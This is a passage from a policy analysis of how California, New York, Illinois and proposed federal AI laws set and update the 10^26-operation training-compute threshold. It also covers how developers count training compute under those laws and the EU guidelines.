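These goals concern how advanced a model or developer is compared with others. SB 1047 would have directed its agency to cover models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. The two bills' goals can lead to opposite recommendations. Suppose that by 2029 the largest training runs use 10^28 operations, and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 can help someone build a biological weapon. An agency following SB 1047's goal should keep that model covered, while the Department, following SB 53's, has a good reason to recommend a threshold that leaves it out.

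The Department has some room to recommend otherwise, because it must also consider the law's purposes. According to the September analysis, the Department was expected to look at capabilities as well as compute. But the Legislature's findings leave it to future legislation to address dangerous models that are behind the frontier. The Department could warn about such models but would find it harder to justify calling them "frontier" models.

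It must take several factors into account:

- similar thresholds in international standards and federal rules;
- the views of academics, industry, the open-source community and government bodies;
- how early a developer can tell whether the law will cover it, ideally before training;
- how simple the test is;
- whether outsiders can verify the result.

Early notice and simplicity are reasons to keep a compute figure, as they were when lawmakers chose one. The case from verifiability is less clear. Cloud companies can confirm a customer's compute, but the public can test a released model's capabilities more easily than it can count the operations used to train it.

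Under the same section, the Department "shall align" its recommendations with any definition in a federal law or regulation, as far as that fits the purposes of the California law. There is little to align with now, because Congress has not passed a frontier AI law and the Bureau of Industry and Security never completed its reporting rule. If Congress adopted 10^27, the Department would have to recommend that figure unless it thought the change would defeat the law's purposes, but the Legislature could still keep 10^26.

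SB 53 does delegate some authority to an agency. The Office of Emergency Services can accept, by regulation, federal requirements that are at least as strict as California's, but it can't change which developers the state law covers.

### The Department's first review

The California Department of Technology invited anyone to comment on the three definitions through an online form and reviewed only comments submitted before 1 June 2026. The Department said it might publish responses with the senders' names and told people not to include confidential information.

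Those are reasonable rules for a public consultation, but developers often treat their training compute as confidential, and Section 22757.14 gives the Department no power to demand it. Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use go to the Office of Emergency Services, which must limit access to the summaries to staff who need them. The Department may therefore have to identify the frontier from public sources, such as Epoch's list of large models, which stops in mid-2025.

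California's online register entry for these reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, listed no filing in August 2026. There is no sign that the Department has published its first report since then, though the report is not due until 1 January 2027. The register already lists a deadline for every year to 2039.

The report should arrive while legislators are working on other AI bills. On 18 November Newsom released an expert panel's recommendations, which included independent safety testing, emergency shutdown orders and limits on using AI to design its own successors, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that legislators could begin introducing bills on 7 December. Neither article mentions a new compute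 threshold.

This is good timing for the Department's advice, but it also makes the old definition more important. If a new bill applies audits or shutdown orders to every "frontier developer", small companies that now have light duties under that definition would face much heavier ones. Legislators would then have a stronger reason to review the threshold before reusing it.

### If the Legislature does nothing

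Section 22757.14 requires no vote, hearing or reply after the Department reports, so the 10^26 figure and the $500 million revenue line could stay in place indefinitely. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Office of the Governor of California (2025) listed the yearly recommendations under the heading "Responsiveness", but the law can change only if legislators pass another bill.

Even a cooperative Legislature would take a while:

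1. The Department stopped accepting comments on 1 June 2026.
2. Its report is due by 1 January 2027.
3. The Legislature could pass a bill during 2027, for the governor to sign that autumn.
4. An ordinary bill would take effect on 1 January 2028.

That is 19 months from the end of the consultation. If compute for the largest models kept growing fivefold a year, it would increase about 13-fold in that time. An urgency bill could take effect immediately, but it needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

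Advisory updating, which a draft federal bill called the Great American AI Act also uses, has some advantages. The Department can recommend replacing compute with another measure, whereas Commerce thought the statute prevented it from replacing MTOPS. A company has little to challenge in court, because a recommendation doesn't change anyone's duties. Elected legislators also remain responsible for deciding how much risk to accept.

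The main weakness of a fixed figure with advice to the legislature is that officials can fail to give the advice and legislators can fail to act on it. The Treasury missed its statutory deadline for reviewing the cash reporting threshold by more than two years, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council did not use its power to recommend a higher bank threshold. If the Department reports on time, California will have avoided a delay like the Treasury's, but officials and legislators could still fail to act on the need for a change. The Legislature could require a committee to vote on each recommendation within, say, 90 days. That would leave the decision with legislators but make the advice harder to ignore.

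### New York and Illinois

The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute, plus distilled models that cost more than $5 million. The California committee noted in its September analysis that the act had no built-in review like SB 53's.

The March 2026 amendments replaced this with California's definition of a covered model, which has no cost test and no distillation rule. The law now covers a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations for $60 million, which the first version would have left out, but no longer covers a distilled model that took 3 × 10^24 operations and cost $6 million. Removing the $100 million test will matter more as compute gets cheaper.

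The new office in New York's Department of Financial Services has a general power to issue rules. SB 1047, by contrast, would have required its agency to update a specific definition by a set deadline, with the old figure applying in the meantime. Without such a clause, the New York office could probably specify how companies file their reports or clarify an unclear term, but it could not replace 10^26 with 10^27.

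Illinois also wrote 10^26 into its statute, SB 315, so changing the number there takes another act.

### Changing a number that three states share

The three states' figure comes from a single executive order, so their agreement is weak evidence that the figure is right. But their agreement makes the figure harder to raise.

A company that operates in all three states has to comply with the lowest threshold. If California alone raised its threshold to 10^27 operations, a developer whose largest model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train would no longer be covered there but would still have duties in New York and Illinois. It would save little, since it would still need to do much of the same safety work. A company that wants relief has to persuade all three legislatures, or persuade Congress to override them.

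Suppose each legislature has a one-in-three chance of raising the figure each year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular state does so within three years is about 70%, but the chance that all three do is only about 35%. The decisions are actually linked, so one state's change could make the others more likely to follow.

Lowering the number is different because one state can do it alone. If California lowered its threshold to 3 × 10^25, developers doing business there would have to comply whatever New York and Illinois did. Companies would complain about losing a common standard, which might make legislators hesitate.

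California's yearly review could help all three states, since legislators in New York and Illinois can use its evidence without paying for their own. It could also make the present figure harder to change. If the Department recommends keeping 10^26 because it still identifies frontier models, opponents of a lower threshold in the other states could cite that advice, even though the Department was not asked to decide which models are dangerous.

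## Federal proposals: from open delegation to a threshold that can only be raised

A federal law could replace the three state thresholds with one, and Congress would then have to decide who may change it. President Biden's 2023 executive order let the Commerce Department define the covered models almost freely. Three later drafts let officials propose changes to Congress but not make them. The FRONTIER Act, which House members introduced in July 2026, would let a Commerce official raise the threshold without Congress but never lower it.

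### Executive Order 14110 and the unfinished Commerce rule

Biden issued Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It required reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". It defined these as broadly trained models with at least tens of billions of parameters that perform well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons.

A company can't easily tell from such a definition whether it has to report. The order therefore told Commerce to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until then, the reporting requirement applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences.

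This power was wider than the one in California's SB 1047. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* points out that California's agency could have changed only the compute figures, while Commerce could choose the technical conditions. If compute had become a poor indicator of a model's ability, Commerce could have switched to test results, for example, without an amendment to the order.

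Commerce never updated the threshold. The Bureau of Industry and Security published its proposed reporting rule on 11 September 2024, more than ten months after the order, and kept the 10^26 figure. Comments closed on 11 October. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had issued a final rule.

It is therefore hard to say whether Commerce would have kept the figure current. It is clearer that a delegation in an executive order can end on the first day of a new presidency. A statutory delegation would be much harder to remove, though a new administration could still decline to use it.

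### How much freedom a statute could give an agency

Congress could copy the order's open delegation into a statute, subject to the constitutional nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from handing its legislative power to an agency. A statute satisfies the doctrine if it gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, and courts have accepted instructions as vague as making rules that are "generally fair and equitable". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes on this ground only twice, both times in 1935.

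Justice Gorsuch argued in a 2019 dissent for a stricter test, under which Congress would make all the relevant policy decisions and agencies would fill in the details. The Court kept the older test in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), so an open delegation to define a frontier model would probably survive. The related major questions doctrine requires clear authority from Congress before an agency decides something of great economic and political importance.

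Courts expect Congress to give an agency more guidance when it delegates more power. A threshold that decides who files a short report needs little guidance. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November 2026, would need more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, the bill would require developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) 30 days to evaluate a covered model before release, with a possible 30-day extension, and generally to carry out the NSA's recommendations. An agency that could freely decide which models needed this review would have considerable power over the whole industry.

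Drafters can guard against both doctrines by stating the threshold's purpose and exactly what the agency may change. Neither doctrine requires them to limit changes to one direction.

### Three drafts that left the decision to Congress

The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or designed for fields such as biology, chemistry or cyber operations. Like the order, it included specialised models, but it dropped the order's lower threshold for biology, so a biological model trained with 10^24 operations would have been exempt.

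The Secretary of Commerce would have recommended changes to this definition, "if any", to Congress at least every two years. The bill required the Secretary to base them on models' ability to pose chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. That instruction is better for catching dangerous models than California's, which directs the state's Department of Technology to find the frontier. But Congress would have had to pass another act to adopt any recommendation.

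Leaving the definition to Congress made some sense in this bill, which would have let a new Commerce Department office prohibit the release of a covered model after a 90-day review. The bill was introduced on 19 December 2024 and expired with that Congress about two weeks later.

The U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), the Hawley-Blumenthal bill (S. 2938), would impose similarly heavy duties. Developers would have to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before releasing a system trained with more than 10^26 operations, and violations would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The Secretary of Energy could propose by rule a completely new definition of the systems covered, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a joint resolution approving it.

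The bill doesn't require the Secretary to propose anything, and it doesn't create a fast procedure for the resolution. A new definition would therefore have to go through an agency rulemaking, and the resolution would then probably need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate.

The bill does more to give Congress evidence. The Secretary would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days and update it every year, including proposals that account for better algorithms. Congress could use the test results to set a new threshold itself. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

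Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the third draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, in June 2026. It also uses a training-compute threshold of 10^26, but its duties would apply only to developers with more than $50 million in yearly revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the Director of CAISI would recommend each year, beginning by 1 January 2028, whether to update key definitions.

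The draft would also have displaced state laws on AI development for three years. If it had become law at the end of 2026, Congress would have received two recommendations before the states regained control. If Congress had ignored both, no legislature would have updated the threshold during those three years.

| Text | Who acts | What could change | What Congress must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Commerce sets conditions | Any technical condition | Nothing |
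| 2024 Senate bill | Commerce recommends | The whole definition | Pass an act |
| S. 2938 | Energy proposes a rule | The whole definition | Pass a joint resolution |
| Great American AI Act draft | CAISI recommends | Key definitions | Pass an act |
| FRONTIER Act | Under Secretary issues a rule | Three thresholds, upward only | Nothing |

### What the FRONTIER Act's thresholds decide

Seven weeks after releasing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced its frontier-model provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The bill replaced the draft's yearly recommendations with a power to raise the thresholds. Unlike the June draft, it would not require an official who found a threshold too high to tell Congress.

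The bill has three levels of duties, which the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out:

- Every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations, publishes a transparency report with each new frontier model and reports critical safety incidents.
- A large frontier developer also publishes a safety framework, hires an outside auditor every year and registers with Commerce. It must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months.
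- A very large frontier developer also hires an independent verification organisation, licensed by Commerce, to assess its safety work continuously. The lines for this level are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

The bill's spending test covers companies that the revenue test in California's SB 53 would miss. A company with $60 million in revenue over three years and $2 billion in AI spending would be large under the bill but not under SB 53. However, a company must meet both the revenue and spending thresholds to count as large under the bill, so one with $40 million in revenue and $3 billion in spending would have only the lightest duties.

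The compute threshold matters more than the others because a developer must cross it to be covered at any level. It also limits the bill's emergency power, which would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development or use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for up to 90. The Secretary could not use this power on a model below the threshold.

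### How section 3(f) works

The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, a new official, would control all three kinds of threshold. In the U.S. House of Representatives text dated 22 July, the day before the bill's introduction, section 3(f) sets out the following process:

1. At least every two years, the Under Secretary reviews the thresholds and decides whether an increase is warranted.
2. Commerce publishes the decision and the reasons for it on its website, even if nothing changes.
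3. To make an increase, the Under Secretary goes through ordinary notice-and-comment rulemaking.
4. The new threshold takes effect no earlier than 180 days after the final rule and applies only to obligations that arise from then on.

Suppose the Under Secretary proposes raising the compute threshold to 10^27 operations on 1 March 2028 and publishes the final rule on 1 December. The new threshold could take effect on 30 May 2029. A developer whose only frontier model was trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would have to report an incident on 20 May but not one on 10 June. It could still owe penalties for failing to report the May incident.

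If training compute kept growing fivefold a year, the largest runs would grow about 2.2-fold during the 180 days. That delay would matter if the threshold were supposed to keep up with the frontier, but it would do little harm to a developer waiting for relief, which would only have to keep reporting for another six months.

The requirement to publish a decision not to act is useful because the Treasury and the Financial Stability Oversight Council both left old thresholds unchanged for years without having to explain why regularly. The Under Secretary could still miss a review, since the bill sets no consequence for missing the deadline.

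### Criteria that can point below the current number

Section 3(f) states what the thresholds should achieve. The Under Secretary must choose the levels best suited to covering the models and developers whose activities present catastrophic risk, and leaving out those whose activities do not. The bill lists several factors to take into account:

| Factor | Direction it usually favours |
|---|---|
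| Better algorithms | Lower compute figure |
| More efficient hardware | Higher compute figure, to spare smaller firms |
| Changes in training costs | Either, but higher if costs fall |
| Inflation | Higher dollar figures |
| Effect on companies with heavier duties | Higher figures, if the burden is excessive |

The first factor creates a contradiction, because the bill aims to cover dangerous models whether or not they are at the frontier. Under the central estimate of efficiency gains, an ability that took 10^26 operations at enactment would take 1.1 × 10^25 at the first two-year review and 1.2 × 10^24 at the second. The Under Secretary would have to consider these gains but could not lower the threshold in response.

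In effect, the section applies this rule at every review:

new threshold = whichever is larger, the current threshold or the level the evidence supports

This formula also makes mistaken increases permanent. Suppose the right level stays at 10^26, each review is equally likely to overestimate or underestimate it, and the Under Secretary acts on every overestimate. The chance of getting through five reviews over ten years without an overestimate is 1 in 32, so the threshold would almost certainly end up too high, even if the officials were competent and unbiased.

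It is unclear whether the Under Secretary could undo an increase. Agencies can normally repeal their own rules, and an official could argue that repeal only restores the number Congress chose. A developer could answer that section 3(f) authorises only increases. After *Loper Bright*, a court would decide without deferring to the agency's interpretation. The SEC had the opposite difficulty with Form 13F, because its statute provides only for lowering the threshold.

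Congress could fix part of this without giving the agency new power by requiring each published review to address whether the threshold should be lowered as well as whether it should be raised. Legislators would then get the evidence they need to lower the threshold themselves, as they would have under the June draft.

### The case for allowing only increases

The sponsors want the law to stay narrow. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as saying that the bill focuses on the largest developers and most advanced models. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said it covers only a "handful of companies". Such narrow coverage is hard to promise with a fixed threshold, because Epoch's median projection is about 235 models above 10^26 by 2030. Letting the Under Secretary raise the threshold could keep the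 law closer to what its sponsors described.

An agency that can only raise the threshold also cannot extend the law to a company that Congress chose to leave out. Violations can cost up to $1 million each per day, so a startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations needs to know whether it will have duties. Under section 3(f), it can plan on having none unless Congress passes another act, no matter who is Under Secretary.

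The limit may also make the bill easier to pass. The White House legislative framework of March 2026 opposed creating a new federal body to regulate AI broadly, as Lennett (2026) reports in *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*. Legislators who share that view may accept an official who can change the definition only to narrow the law's coverage.

These are good reasons to restrict an agency's power to lower the threshold, but weaker reasons to prohibit it altogether. If an official lowered the figure to 10^25, a startup that trained a model just above that level would owe transparency and incident reports, but not audits unless it also met the revenue and spending tests. At $3 per chip-hour, a developer would need to pay for about five runs of 10^26 operations in three years to reach $1 billion on compute alone. The bill would therefore still protect most small developers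 from its heaviest duties.

An increase-only rule would be easier to defend if Congress started with a low threshold. Legislators could set 10^25 and let the agency raise it as officials learned which models were harmless. The FRONTIER Act starts at 10^26, so the agency couldn't lower the threshold if that proved too high.

### No limit on an increase

Section 3(f) sets no maximum. An official who opposed the law could propose a threshold of 10^32 operations. The largest training run on Epoch's list took about 5 × 10^26 in 2025. Even if compute kept growing fivefold a year, no developer would reach 10^32 until about 2033. Until then, nobody would have to publish a report or disclose an incident, and the emergency power would not apply to any model.

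The official would have to justify the threshold under the bill's criteria. The official could not justify a threshold that exempted every existing model if tests showed that some of them could help an attacker build a weapon. A court could strike down such a threshold as arbitrary, as Judge Collyer did with MetLife's designation.

But somebody would have to sue, and a plaintiff in federal court must usually show a concrete injury. The companies that benefit from an increase would have no reason to sue, and a member of the public would struggle to prove harm from no longer receiving a report. State attorneys general might have a better case, because the bill lets them opt in to receive developers' reports and an increase would take some of those reports away. By contrast, a company that an agency brought under the law could plainly sue. The courts would therefore be a stronger check on a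 threshold that was too low than on one that was too high.

A less extreme increase would be even safer from challenge. An Under Secretary could raise the threshold to 10^28, cite growth in frontier compute and the burden on developers, and dismiss the evidence about smaller models as preliminary. A judge might disagree with the decision but still find it reasonable.

Congress could respond during the waiting period, but the President could veto a resolution blocking the increase. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, who would therefore also answer only to the administration. The 2024 Senate bill required Senate confirmation for the equivalent official, which would at least let senators question a nominee about the threshold.

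### A range in both directions

Congress could keep the agency's power within limits and still let it follow the evidence. The compute provision could read:

> The Under Secretary may by regulation set the computing threshold at any quantity from 10^25 to 10^27 operations. Before lowering it, the Under Secretary shall publish test results showing that models below the current threshold present catastrophic risk.

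The agency could raise or lower the threshold tenfold from its starting point of 10^26. Raising it to 10^27 would roughly halve the number of models covered in 2030, on Epoch's median projection. The agency could not exempt the largest known models, because Grok 4 is already estimated at half of 10^27 and later runs are probably larger.

The bottom of the range gives the agency some time to respond to better algorithms. How much depends on the yearly efficiency gain, g:

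years until the same ability needs 10^25 operations = log 10 ÷ log g

| Yearly gain (g) | Years until the range runs out |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 2.1 |
| 6 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.0 |

On the central estimate, the agency would reach the lower limit at about its first biennial review. Congress would then have to extend the range or accept that the law missed some models. A range from 10^24 to 10^28 would last twice as long, but its upper limit would be 10,000 times its lower limit, which would leave most of the decision to the agency.

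The range partly answers the objection about covering new companies, because Congress would have voted for the lower limit. A startup planning a run of 5 × 10^25 operations would know from the start that it might have to report. The bill's existing timing rule could also protect it from surprises. If a lower threshold took effect on 30 May 2029, a developer that had released a model of that size in 2027 would not have to produce a transparency report for that release, but it would have to report a serious incident in June.

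A threshold at the bottom of the range could cover many models. The highest outside estimate for the EU's 10^25 threshold was 2,007 models. Under the earlier assumptions about reporting costs, reporting on that many would cost developers and officials about $166 million a year. That is an extreme case, and a single report per developer would cost less, but the potential expense is a reason to require test results before the agency lowers the threshold.

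### A cap on each increase

If legislators want to keep the increase-only design, they can at least limit how quickly the number rises:

> After each two-year review, the Under Secretary may raise the computing threshold once, to no more than three times its current level. The Under Secretary may later reverse all or part of an increase but may not set the threshold below 10^26 operations.

If Congress passed this in 2027, the highest possible thresholds would be:

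- 3 × 10^26 after the first review, in 2029.
- 9 × 10^26 after the second, in 2031.
- 2.7 × 10^27 after the third, in 2033.

A hostile official could not raise the threshold enough in one step to exempt every developer. If frontier compute only doubled each year from Grok 4's level, the largest runs would use about 8 × 10^27 operations by mid-2029, nearly 27 times the highest permitted threshold. The cap would fail only if growth almost stopped. For example, if the largest run were still 5 × 10^26 operations in 2031, the second increase could exempt every developer.

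Without the words "once" and "after each two-year review", an official could raise the threshold 243-fold by issuing five consecutive rules, each within the limit. The clause on reversing an increase settles the uncertainty in section 3(f) and lets officials correct an overestimate.

The cap would help an overloaded agency less, because the first permitted increase would leave the threshold well below 10^27. It also doesn't address dangerous models below 10^26.

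| | Section 3(f) | Two-way range | Capped increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible figure | 10^26 | 10^25 | 10^26 |
| Highest after one review | No limit | 10^27 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Highest after three reviews | No limit | 10^27 | 2.7 × 10^27 |
| Can officials undo an increase? | Unclear | Yes | Yes |

The two drafts could also be combined, with a range that limits the threshold in both directions and a cap that limits only increases. A threefold cap on decreases would be too tight because, on the central estimate, the compute needed for a given ability falls about ninefold between reviews. Neither draft would cover a distilled model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations, so Congress would still need to include a power to designate such models.

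The case for letting an agency raise or lower the compute threshold doesn't extend to the revenue and spending thresholds. Congress could index those, as it did with merger thresholds, and leave only the compute threshold to the agency's judgment.

### The bill's status and the November revision

The FRONTIER Act was introduced on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House referred it to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that in September Obernolte hoped for a November hearing and thought the House might vote on a combined AI bill in December.

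Trahan has since begun revising it. She released a new summary on 19 November, but the full text was still unavailable ten days later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that she may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would expand incident reporting and add audits for companies that use AI to build its successors. Neither account mentions a change to section 3(f).

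The main change concerns state laws and would make an increase under section 3(f) much less risky. The July bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Trahan's summary from that month names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. If those laws no longer applied and the Under Secretary then raised the federal threshold to 10^27, a developer with a 3 × 10^26 model could escape both federal and state reporting.

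Under the November version, the federal act would leave in place state laws that protect the public more than it does. The three states could keep requiring reports from that developer if the final text treats a lower compute threshold as more protective. But raising the federal threshold could still influence California, because its Department of Technology must align its advice with federal definitions.

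The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't passed by then expires. Democrats will control both chambers in the next Congress, so Trahan would reintroduce the bill as a member of the majority.

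## Fixing the number and delegating the rules for counting operations

Congress could keep the threshold of 10^26 operations in the statute and let an agency decide only how developers count toward it. Only Congress could then change the figure, but the agency's counting rules could still affect which models exceed it. Building a model takes many kinds of computing, and the total depends on which ones the developer includes.

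According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute, and published estimates usually cover only the final pre-training run. The American laws count more than that run, so someone has to decide which operations to include. If the legislature doesn't assign that decision, each developer will make it for itself until a court rules otherwise.

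### Two ways to estimate the total

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common methods. The first starts from the model's design:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Processing a token (a piece of text) takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. This estimate suits dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

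The second method starts from the hardware:

operations = chips × seconds × peak speed of each chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the peak speed that the chips reach. Suppose a developer trains a dense model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. The run takes 100 days on 30,000 H100 chips, each running at 40% of its peak of 989 trillion operations per second.

- From the design: 6 × 10^12 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^25 operations.
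- From the hardware: 30,000 × 8.64 million × 989 trillion × 0.4 = 1.03 × 10^26 operations.

The first estimate is below the American threshold and the second is above it. Part of the gap can come from crashes, after which the chips repeat work that the formula counts only once. Developers also save memory by discarding intermediate results and recomputing them, which can increase the arithmetic by as much as a third. The formula also leaves out some of the work of processing long passages of text, though this is usually small for large models.

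Utilisation is also easy to get wrong. A monitoring tool may show that a chip is busy 90% of the time, even though it reaches only 40% of its peak speed. A developer who used the 90% figure would get 2.3 × 10^26 operations for the same run.

One of the Commission's examples probably contains an error of this kind. Its "Model H" has 1 billion parameters and took 370,000 H100 chip-hours to train. The Commission estimates 6.5 × 10^23 operations, assuming 50% utilisation. The model would have needed about 108 trillion training tokens for the design formula to give the same result, three times as many as any other language model in the annex. Either the chips ran far below 50% utilisation, or the hours included work that the formula doesn't count.

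The Commission accepts any method if the provider judges its estimate to be accurate within 30%. The provider must document its assumptions, and a notification must give the total to two significant figures. Heim and Koessler argued in 2024 that the exact method was not critical, because training compute was growing fourfold a year. At that rate, 30% is a little over two months of growth. This is a good argument about how many models a law will cover over a decade, but it doesn't help a company close to the threshold. With a 30% margin, a developer that reports 7.7 × 10^25 operations may have used 10^26.

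### Experiments and synthetic data

California's definition, reproduced in the California Department of Technology's call for comments, counts compute from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" the developer makes to an earlier foundation model. The House text of the FRONTIER Act has almost the same clause. The Commission's general rule is wider, covering all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The Commerce Department's unfinished 2024 proposal produced no enforcement practice for Congress to copy.

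Developers run many experiments before the main training run. The Commission does not count experiments that helped only by teaching staff something, or tests of the finished model. The American clauses start the count at the original training run, so they probably exclude experiments too. Excluding them seems right, because a company's experiments usually improve all its later models, and there is no obvious way to divide their compute among those models.

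A failed run is harder to classify. Suppose a run breaks down after 4 × 10^25 operations and the developer resumes from a copy saved at 3 × 10^25. The first 3 × 10^25 operations should count because they helped produce the final model, but the last 10^25 were wasted and should not. If the developer starts over instead, none of the 4 × 10^25 should count. A cloud company could confirm the chip-hours, but it probably couldn't tell which ones contributed to the model.

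Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has generated. The European Commission counts the operations used to generate it, including operations used for samples that the developer discards. Generating the data can take more computing than training on it. If the model generating the data and the model being trained are the same size, generating 100 tokens takes about 200 operations per parameter, and training on ten of them takes about 60.

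The Commission makes an exception for publicly accessible synthetic data, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. A developer could therefore reduce its count by publishing its synthetic data, though competitors could then use it. Neither American clause mentions synthetic data. Generating data doesn't modify a model, so a developer could reasonably leave that computation out of its count. A regulator could answer that the clauses list what the count must "include" and don't exclude anything else.

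### Reinforcement learning and later fine-tuning

Both American clauses explicitly count reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler had recommended counting only pre-training, for three reasons. Scaling laws relate a model's performance to its pre-training compute. Fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and about 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Developers fine-tune models so often that recounting each time would be impractical.

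The second reason has become much weaker now that reinforcement learning can account for a substantial share of a model's total training compute. The third reason still has some force. A model that has used 9.8 × 10^25 operations at release crosses the American threshold if its developer later adds 3 × 10^24. The European Commission treats all later work by the same provider as part of the same model, and tells providers to track the total throughout the model's life.

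A model's attempts during reinforcement learning also use compute. The Commission's general rule seems to count this compute, since the attempts contribute to what the model learns. But the guidelines leave out the training of reward models, the separate models that grade the attempts. An agency could usefully settle such details, which legislators would have little reason to debate.

### Merged and distilled models

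A developer can combine two models by averaging their parameters, which takes almost no computing. The Commission adds up the compute that went into both, so combining two models of 6 × 10^25 operations each would give a model that counts as 1.2 × 10^26.

But both models may come from the same base. If the base took 5 × 10^25 operations and each version added 10^25, the total is 7 × 10^25 if the developer counts the base once and 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts the base twice. The guidelines don't settle this. Counting the base once makes more sense, because the developer performed only 7 × 10^25 operations. The American clauses refer to "a preceding foundation model", so they fit a merger of two models poorly.

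For distillation, the Commission excludes the compute used to train the teacher but counts the compute the teacher uses to generate private data for the student. The American clauses probably exclude the teacher's training too, because the student has its own training run. In the earlier designation example, the distilled model took 3 × 10^24 operations and its teacher took 2 × 10^26. If an agency added the teacher's compute, the student's total would rise about 68-fold to 2.03 × 10^26.

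That would cover capable distilled models without having to designate them. It would also cover the small, harmless models that companies routinely distil from large ones to save money. A company that had copied a model through a competitor's public service would not know how much compute to add.

### Sparse models and low-precision arithmetic

A sparse model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Suppose a model with 1 trillion parameters uses 50 billion of them per token and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The design formula gives 6 × 10^24 operations if it counts only the parameters in use and 1.2 × 10^26 if it counts all of them. The lower figure is correct because training never performed the other operations. For this reason, the European Commission limits the formula to dense models. For other models, it multiplies the number of training passes by the operations in each pass.

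Precision is the number of digits a chip keeps in each calculation. A developer that switches from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic can run about twice as many operations per second on an H100. The Commission counts every operation equally regardless of precision, and the American phrase "integer or floating-point operations" doesn't weight them by precision either.

An agency might count each 8-bit operation as half an operation. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^26 of them would then have a total of 7.5 × 10^25, and the law would no longer cover it. The 2006 supercomputer formula, which ignored arithmetic below 64 bits, would have a larger effect, putting the total for most modern AI models close to zero.

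| Item | SB 53 and FRONTIER Act | Commission guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Probably out | Out, if only the staff learned from them |
| Generating synthetic data | Probably out | In, unless publicly accessible |
| Reinforcement learning | In | In, except for training reward models |
| Fine-tuning by the same developer | In | In |
| Merged models | Unclear | In, for every model merged |
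| Training a distillation teacher | Probably out | Out |
| Low-precision operations | Full weight | Full weight |

### When another company modifies the model

Suppose a company releases an open-weight model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations, and a second company adds 4 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning. Training the finished model took 1.2 × 10^26 operations in total, but neither company used more than 10^26.

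California defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to meet the threshold. On the most natural reading, neither company qualifies, so nobody has to report on a model that is above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act covers an entity that has trained a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. That quantity could be the company's own computing or the model's total. If it is the total, a startup that spent a few hundred dollars fine-tuning an open model of 2 × 10^26 operations could become a frontier developer. An agency with authority over the counting rules could fix either problem.

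The bill already gives the Under Secretary of Commerce a little influence over the counting rules. Within 180 days of enactment, the Under Secretary must set criteria for a "substantial modification", a term that also appears in the counting clause. But the bill defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys a frontier model, such as releasing its parameters. This is circular, because the counting clause uses the term to decide whether a model is a frontier model. The practical effect would probably be small, since releasing a model's parameters takes no training compute.

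Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. In the example, the second company used half as much compute as the first, so it would become the provider. It would also have the systemic-risk duties, because training the original model took more than 10^25 operations.

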